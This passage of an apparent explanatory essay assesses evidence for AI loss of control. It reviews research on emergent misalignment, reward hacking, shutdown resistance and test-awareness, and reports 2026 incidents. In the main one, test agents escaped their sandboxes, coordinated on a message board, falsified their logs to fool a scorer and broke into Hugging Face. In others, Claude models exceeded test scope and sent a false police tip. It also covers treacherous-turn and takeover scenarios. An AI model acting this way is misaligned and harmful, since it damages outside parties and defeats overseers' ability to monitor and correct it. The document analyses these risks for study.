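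Other groups soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that correspond to characters, including a "toxic" one. Training on bad advice seems to strengthen that character, which then appears in answers on unrelated subjects. Further training on a few hundred good examples reversed the misalignment.

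In one of the rejected AI papers, the agent that Kirgis and colleagues assigned to study personas found that training on only the style of a misaligned model, without the harmful content, did not lead to broad misbehaviour. The human researchers thought this finding was potentially interesting.

No commercial developer trains a model on thousands of examples of sabotage. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice. Researchers at Anthropic took a model that had learned about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks the company uses. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to reason about malicious goals, and in about 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that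 cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Few people would have predicted that this would work. Google reported another side effect of training in October 2026. An accidental penalty on shortcuts in a model's written reasoning led the model to mention its shortcuts less without making it more honest about them.

In a much more capable system, too, training can change behaviour far more than its content suggests, and experts can fail to predict the change. The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to such a system, because they vary with the model, the training data and the questions, and show no clear trend with model size. The hostile answers were also crude enough for anyone to notice, and the praise for dictators appeared at random rather than as part of a plan. A more capable system might be easier to correct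 if its good character is more firmly established, or harder if it can detect when people are checking.

### Being switched off

Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the research group Palisade, tested something like this in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave thirteen models simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown would come before they finished. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when explicitly instructed not to. One did so in up to 97 per cent of trials under some wordings of the instructions, while others rarely or never did.

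The way the prompt was written greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. They resisted more when it suggested that they would never run again, which looks like self-preservation. They were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the part of the prompt that developers use for standing rules. The researchers had expected the opposite, because companies train models to give those rules priority.

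Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offer a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had instructions both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and may have given the task priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that the shutdown took precedence, the models they examined stopped resisting. The Palisade team replied that it had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance in most models but did not eliminate it in all of them. Training may also have rewarded models for getting round obstacles, in which case they could treat a shutdown as another obstacle without having any wish to survive.

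A system that keeps working after being told to stop may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may be one that prioritises finishing its task over obeying. The operator faces the same immediate problem either way, but the difference matters greatly for forecasts. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding, however capable the system was. They would not fix a system that prioritised its task, and its resistance would become more effective as it became more capable. The experiments don't establish which explanation is true of current models. All the models tested had short, simple tasks, and none had to make a long-term plan to stay in operation. The Palisade team does not regard them as a present threat.

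### Do artificial tests invite what they find?

Critics say that much of this research is staged. In their view, an experimenter writes a scenario in which a machine faces shutdown, a language model trained on a great deal of science fiction continues the story, and the experimenter interprets the result as rebellion. Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with attempts half a century ago to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They ask for control conditions, clear hypotheses and less talk of what a model "wants".

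This is a good objection to a single alarming transcript, and a fairly good one to the shutdown experiments, where changing the wording can take the behaviour from nearly always occurring to never occurring. It is much weaker against emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues had control conditions, were not looking for the effect, and asked questions that didn't invite hostility. It also doesn't explain the cheating that METR and Epoch AI recorded, since both wanted the models to do the tasks properly. However, METR adds that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

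Experimenters' more general answer is that they build artificial situations to learn whether a behaviour is possible at all, and that real use is so extensive that rare situations will arise anyway. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. A behaviour that occurs once in a million decisions would occur about a thousand times in such a month. But this answer only supports claims that a behaviour is possible, and people often quote the results as if they showed how frequently it occurs.

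Artificial test conditions can also hide bad behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments of 2025, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of cases where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was in a test. Those statements may not reflect what the model was actually tracking, but they suggest that a model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned extensively about its evaluation environment. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the grading because they think it is increasingly impractical to conceal it from capable models.

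METR finds Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports such obvious faults would probably also catch more serious ones. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well. Test results would be the same in either case, and METR says that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

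## What real incidents show

Real incidents show how long people who are busy with other things take to notice a harm, decide what to do and act. Experiments show this less well, because researchers know that something may go wrong and can usually stop it when it does. A well-documented early incident is the "flash crash" on American stock markets on 6 May 2010.

### The crash of May 2010

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of large American companies. The firm set it to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume,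 whatever the price.

That rule led the selling program to sell faster when fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and raised the volume by passing them to one another. The rule looks cautious because a large order does less damage in a busy market, but the fast traders were absorbing few of the contracts. In one stretch of 14 seconds, they handled more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

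The price fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes after 2.41. Then software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped trading in response to unusual prices, and with so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

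By three o'clock most prices were back to sensible levels. Newspapers reported that around $1 trillion in market value had briefly disappeared. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from earlier levels. Sales at half the earlier price fell within that limit, so those sellers were not compensated.

The exchange's five-second pause was automatic, under a rule its staff had written beforehand. In the inequality for sudden harm, such a rule cuts the time to notice, decide and act to almost nothing. Regulators soon applied the same idea to individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A later system prevents trades outside a moving band of prices.

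Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself. The official report came out almost five months later and was still incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large fake orders that they said had contributed to the fall. The regulators had not identified such orders as a cause.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by using one particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

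*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. When they write that agents "believed" or "wanted" something, they are relying on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

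The sandboxes had a gap, because all the agents downloaded software from the same internal store. On 8 July one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the store and found that it could create folders there, so it used a folder's name to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined, and in five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

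Within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the hidden data for any task. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, submitting that data would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI was not using.

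The agents organised themselves to do it. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. They also persuaded one agent that still had a very large budget, which reasoned "Sacrifice rational" before agreeing.

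### The attack and its discovery

Some agents treated Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted the credentials on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data, and that afternoon another agent made the servers run its commands. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to help, and about 700 took part in all.

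According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 of the units that process users' datasets, obtained internal passwords, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service. Along the way, they used a leaked account at another company to store files, and they broke into a customer's application on a cloud service and used the application as a base.

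At about 1.30 am on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it found out only because they were still breaking into its research systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity in those systems. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

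### Signs in May, June and July

OpenAI's report also records a series of earlier events, which the table sets beside the company's response at the time.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes in the software store during training, asking one another for a missing file | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the store to reach the internet | A team noticed an agent using the message board and the internet |
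| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store during an ExploitGym run | Investigated an alarm, found the message board and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker |
| 7 July | Began new cybersecurity tests | Approved the restart |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The June entry supports Axios, since responders knew by 27 June that agents in this same test were talking to one another and using the store to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the importance of the message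 board.

Whether the attack was sudden therefore depends on which event you count from. People had about half a day between the first successful theft of data from Hugging Face's servers and the point when the agents were running their own commands there. Counting from the first note in the store, they had 60 days. The agents did little to hide the message board from staff, who had already seen it. Staff took a day to notice it in June, and the response failed when the people on call judged that the test could continue.

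OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is believable for this attack because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch agents that don't write about their actions.

### What surprised an investigator

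Cotra had worked on the dangers of AI for years and began the investigation knowing the outline of what had happened. Afterwards Cotra described five mistaken expectations:

- **Scale.** Cotra expected a few separate escapes, or one agent that had launched several helpers, and found 1,200 agents that had started independently.
- **Communication.** Reports of agents leaving "notes" had sounded like a misunderstanding or an occasional accident. There were several message boards, including one that agents had set up five hours before the main one.
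- **Motive.** Cotra thought the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal answers, when most wanted to learn about the scorer.
- **Altruism.** Agents helped one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks or damaged them.
- **Falsified records.** Agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, which Cotra learned only on the second-to-last day of the investigation.

The mistake about motive was common. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on 22 July that the model had broken in to cheat "by stealing the answers", and OpenAI still gave this as the main explanation in its August report. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven gave learning about the scorer or getting access to it as a reason, and 89 gave finding solutions or other agents' records, so most gave both. The main aim was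 learning about the scorer for around 60 agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely, but they fit the messages, in which many agents already treated their tasks as impossible.

A wrong guess about motive can lead to the wrong defence. A defender who expected agents to steal answers would have secured them, but the agents would have kept looking for the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would have helped more. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

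The attack was still not an unimagined event in the sense that Carpenter and colleagues use. Researchers had written for years about agents that cheat on tests, escape from sandboxes or cooperate in secret. The scenario "agents escape from a cybersecurity test and break into a company that hosts AI datasets" is specific enough for an insurer to estimate a loss, and it would not have seemed absurd in 2025. Parts of it had already happened inside OpenAI by the end of June.

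The route was much harder to foresee. It ran through a shared software store, folder names, a misread research paper and a scorer that OpenAI wasn't using. Cotra's surprises show that an expert can know the kind of event, and even that it has happened, and still be wrong about its size, motive and mechanism. This supports a modest version of the claim about foresight, which is that people may predict the general kind of harm from AI quite well and still miss the details they would need to prevent it.

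### Claude outside its tests

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

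Anthropic's first search missed some runs, which the company came across in August 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case found among them, dating from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that might have involved the internet, and found nothing else as serious. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company was keeping the records.

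The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is about one run in five, too many to dismiss as a freak result, though the model was again running without its normal safeguards.

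On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases, from both tests and ordinary work inside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions such as running commands on a server through a basic flaw, getting round a fee or access restriction to reach data, and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects.

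On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about a real killing, on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. In the tip form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

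Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These rules did not forbid filling in forms. They amounted to a small risk analysis, which failed as such analyses usually do, by missing a possibility nobody had thought of, in this case a police tip line.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known about the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was slight, but Claude caused it in seconds, long before Anthropic noticed.

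### A warning, a security failure or too much persistence

Cotra sees the July attack as a warning of AI takeover. Six months earlier, the typical public example of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file it was not supposed to see. In the July attack, more than a thousand agents ran research projects together and tried to cover their tracks. Cotra estimates that this was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

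Cotra expects the next step to be a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents keeps running inside an AI company without the staff knowing. The group could disable the monitoring meant to find it and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control AI development, and later the governments and armies that depended on it. Cotra wrote in late August that leading agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment within six months. That is a much more limited forecast than a takeover by February 2027.

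On 19 July, during the second intrusion, agents running on a different internal model came across keys and tools that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Nobody had planned this, and most of the earlier agents had stopped a week before. Work can evidently pass from one model to another without any agent trying to keep running after its test.

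The weak point in Cotra's reading is "more than half," because nobody has a scale for measuring how close agents are to a takeover. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents tampered with their records to deceive an automated scorer, never to deceive people. A takeover would require agents to hide from staff for months and to have goals that last longer than a test. Cotra argues that these agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to deceive people. That is plausible, but the incident doesn't show that future agents will try to do so.

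Other readers see these incidents as failures of ordinary security. The agents shared a login for the software store, the store did not keep its users apart, and staff let a compromised test continue. Anthropic's break-ins began with a connection that should not have existed. A sandbox with no link to any shared service would have prevented nearly all of this, though each agent's software would have had to be prepared in advance.

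This reading better explains how the agents got out than how quickly they did so. OpenAI had closed the known holes on 5 and 6 July. The earliest agents in the investigators' records started at about nine in the evening, UTC, on 7 July, and OpenAI logged the first successful connection to the outside internet at six minutes past midnight. The agents then found several flaws in the store that its maker had not known about. Good security practice would still have helped, but a team facing agents like these has to find its mistakes within hours.

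OpenAI and Anthropic both put much of the blame on persistence. Anthropic uses the word for cases where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. During that training, some agents earned rewards by cheating or probing the systems around them, and such probing became more common. In the test, agents were more likely to join the message board if their tasks were hard or they had longer to think.

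The agents' reasoning fits this reasonably well. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger from a hijacked account. The usual response was closer to that of one agent, which called the attack "outside intended scope", noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack, and carried on. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

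Persistence doesn't explain as well why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. OpenAI suggests they carried over habits from training in which they were supposed to collaborate. If so, this is another example of training that affects behaviour beyond its purpose, as in the experiments on misaligned behaviour. It would also mean that developers can't predict what a group of agents will do by watching one agent work alone.

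OpenAI reports that models were more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems in the same test when given the instructions it uses in its products. These are the company's own preliminary results, but the risk could fall by even more than that, because an agent that attacks would have fewer others to work with through a message board. The models ran without these instructions in July because the test was research, which AI companies do on their most capable models.

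The three readings mostly address different questions. Bengio and colleagues say that active loss of control requires an ability, a propensity to use it and an opportunity. Persistence accounts for the propensity, and poor security accounts for the opportunity. Cotra's reading is the most speculative because it is a forecast of what happens as ability grows. People did not lose control in July by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because regaining it was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI stopped the test within about a day of the alarm.

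### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The scope of their review excluded the message boards that agents used in May, the second intrusion and OpenAI's own response. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the question that matters most for Cotra's forecast.

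OpenAI supplied the data and could remove anything that was not public. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the rest are paraphrased, and it removed details of how the research model was trained. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the gaps they mark, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They could not question the research model themselves. In the version on METR's site, they disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their findings.

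Many individual records were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about the altered records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of their records had been altered in places, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different copy, but the outside investigators had to work from the altered records.

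### From incidents to catastrophe

Incidents are good evidence that something can happen. In July 2026, an incident showed that escaped agents can cooperate, which a sceptic could previously have said happened only in thought experiments. Incidents also provide real response times, which are hard to get in any other way.

| Incident | Time the harm took | When those responsible found out | What ended it |
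|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Under five minutes for the main fall | During the fall, too late to choose a response | An automatic pause |
| Hugging Face attack | Two to three days | 20 July, a week after it ended | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| False police tip | Seconds | 72 days later | A spam filter |

The pause in Chicago worked as its designers intended, but luck played a large part in how the other two incidents ended. If the coordinating agents had not stopped on 12 July, Hugging Face would have had to fight off a much larger and better organised attack. If the website had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

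The incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four break-ins, the British test and the police tip make seven incidents, all of which people could contain or repair. Even if one in ten such incidents were irreversible, the chance of seven reversible ones in a row would be $0.9^7$, or about 48 per cent. If one in a hundred were irreversible, the chance would be 93 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. This calculation also treats the incidents as independent, which they aren't, because four of them came from tests built by the same partner.

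The sample is also skewed in both directions. Companies wrote most of the accounts and could only describe incidents they had found, so agents that hide well are missing. But most of the serious cases came from hacking tests with the safeguards turned off, where one would expect the worst behaviour. An office assistant with normal safeguards would probably behave better.

All these harms were also largely reversible. Exchanges can cancel trades, and a company can replace its passwords and rebuild its servers. None of the incidents involved a pathogen, a weapon or a power grid in winter, where the first failure might do permanent damage before anyone could learn from it.

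## What scenarios and war games show about human control

People might not get a second chance after a new pathogen or a winter power grid failure, so it is too dangerous to wait for such events to learn about them. Researchers can rehearse them instead. In a scenario analysis, they write out how a disaster could unfold and ask what would have to be true at each step. In a war game, people play the officials in charge and decide what to do as news comes in.

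Scenarios and war games are good at finding gaps. Someone writing a scenario about how an AI system gets from a data centre into a power station will notice if a step is missing, and a war game player who asks for a list of the most vulnerable power stations will find out whether one exists. Neither method shows how likely the disaster is, even if the exercise is repeated, because the designers include it from the start.

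RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run many such games. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the US government will deal with general AI mainly by passing laws in advance, because the effects could be so large and are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want officials to practise responding to some.

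### A system that waits

One route to an abrupt catastrophe is what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". A system whose goals conflict with its developers' has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since they would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to stop them, that reason disappears. The developers would see a sudden change in behavior, though the system's goals might have been the same for years.

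If Bostrom is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of a system's goals. Suppose an honest system passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 95 per cent. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the system is honest by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who was initially 50 per cent confident that the system was honest would be about 60 per cent confident after ten independent passes.

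This route is difficult because the system needs a goal that outlasts any single task. It also has to recognise tests, hide its goal through all of them and through further training, and judge correctly when it can win. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before people could lose control, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. A system that is only fairly good at deception will probably get caught, which is the best reason to expect some warning. But developers could waste that warning by training the system until the deception no longer shows, because the goal might remain.

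The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects the period of clumsy deception to be short, if it comes at all. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and the wrong ones, and that the expected result of building it with anything like present methods is human extinction. Its first argument is that progress won't stop at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the best. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any person.

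MIRI's example of Go is good evidence that AI can go quickly from below human level to above it where it can practise, but much weaker evidence about politics or war. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself under fixed rules. A system planning a takeover would get one attempt and could not fully rehearse how people would react.

### A failure that spreads

An AI catastrophe could also happen without any hostile plan. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces how a local fault might grow. Communications need electricity, deliveries need communications, and hospitals and food shops need deliveries. If many organisations use the same AI model, one mistake in it can appear in all of them at once. A single bad action may also start failures that continue even if the AI stops running.

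A simple sum shows why such systems can seem safe until shortly before they fail. If each failure causes $m$ further failures on average, one initial fault leads to an expected total of

$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$

as long as $m$ is below 1. With $m = 0.5$ the total is 2 failures, with 0.9 it is 10, and with 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until there is little left to break. Real infrastructure is much less uniform than this, but engineers could still connect more and more systems for years, see only small outages, and then have an enormous one.

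For that to happen, the backups have to fail under the same conditions as the main systems, and the damage has to hinder repairs. Engineers who can't telephone one another, for example, take longer to restore the telephone network. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work from 2010 in which networks that depended on each other were more fragile than the same networks considered separately. They add that such models don't establish a path to extinction. A cascade also has no adversary behind it deliberately blocking repairs. It could plausibly cause a terrible winter, but it is much less plausible that it would end humanity's prospects.

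### An invention nobody had listed

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Physicists could not have known beforehand that bombs would need rare ingredients and large-scale industry. According to the hypothesis, the urn contains a black ball, and people will eventually draw it unless they become much better at preventing its use.

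General AI could speed up the drawing of inventions from the urn. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider AI that produces a century of technological progress within a decade. If one ball in 1,000 were black, 500 draws would give about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether they took a hundred years or ten. But at the faster pace, people would have a tenth of the time to develop a defence against each dangerous invention before the next one came.

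The Washington Times (2025) reports a related warning by RAND's Jim Mitre, who told a US Senate committee that general AI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". Mitre was describing an advantage for whoever builds such a weapon first, which lasts only until others can copy it. The danger of a home-made bomb, by contrast, is that everyone can copy it. Turning the idea for either one into a working device usually takes materials, testing and time. Software needs the least of these, so an unlisted discovery would probably have abrupt effects there first.

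This route doesn't require a misaligned AI, since an obedient system could make the discovery for a careless or malicious owner. It also depends more than the other routes on people's limited foresight. Bostrom has described black balls as a general category, but no insurer could estimate the loss from one.

### From capability to extinction

Getting from any of these beginnings to human extinction takes several more steps. Sienicki and Sienicki set out a sequence in which a hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and people then fail to preserve or rebuild enough to recover. They require separate evidence for each step. For example, a high score on a mathematics test is evidence about capability, but not about whether hospitals have generators.

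They also separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it is permanent:

$P(E) = P(C)(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$

Here $C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, $E$ is an existential outcome, and $Q$ is the chance of avoiding $E$ once $C$ has happened. The last term covers slow routes to $E$, such as gradual disempowerment. With invented figures of 10 per cent for $P(C)$ and 95 per cent for $Q$, the first term is 0.5 per cent.

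$Q$ can fall even when safeguards make everyone safer. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 9.5 to 2 per cent and the chance of a permanent one from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. $Q$ then falls from 95 to about 83 per cent, because the catastrophes that still happen are more likely to be permanent. Anyone who judged the safeguards by $Q$ alone would wrongly conclude that they had made things worse.

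Sceptics sometimes argue that the disaster is unlikely because it requires a long chain of steps, and blocking any one of them would prevent it. If each of six steps had a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain would have a 1.6 per cent chance. At 90 per cent each, it would have a 53 per cent chance, and nobody has good evidence for either figure. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the argument because AI is already harmful and gets more dangerous as it gets more sophisticated. That doesn't answer the sceptics, because present harms fall far short of extinction. A better reply is that the steps aren't independent, since a system clever enough to defeat attempts to stop it would probably also be good at obstructing recovery.

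*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study led by Michael Vermeer, examined the final steps to extinction through nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Vermeer also wrote about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the study found that AI could possibly cause extinction, though this would be extremely difficult, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than the other two. Much of the difficulty is that even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places.

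The study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control of important physical systems, people who would help without exposing the plan, and a way to keep itself running after everyone had died. Power stations and chip factories need constant maintenance, so an AI that killed the maintenance workers too early would soon stop working.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control would not need to hurry. It could make some people build weapons and use them against the rest, and if people never regained control, it would have billions of years to finish. This answers the point about survivors well, but it assumes that the AI already has control. RAND's result still counts heavily against extinction by a single blow or by accident. If the reply is right, people might lose control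 in a week and die out over centuries, so only the loss of control would have to be sudden.

### The Robot Insurgency game

Smith and colleagues describe a game about such a week. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, in two-hour sessions that required no preparation.

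The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

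The players' first difficulty was deciding whom to respond to.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

These responses exclude one another, because a government that has just mobilised against China can't easily ask it for help a few days later. In terms of the inequality for sudden harm, the players noticed the attack at once but could not safely decide what to do. This problem also arises outside war games, since Hugging Face and OpenAI both spent days in July 2026 not knowing whose agents had broken in.

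The players also wanted to shut down the affected machines, but didn't know which machines were most at risk, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could organise a shutdown. Private companies run most of these systems, and some of the robots would have come from abroad. A shutdown command sent over a network might not work if the agents controlled the network, so some players wanted physical off switches built into the machines. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet links it needed to organise a response.

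In two of the games, players argued about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous robots, but others thought crowds would smash equipment the country needed. Players' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

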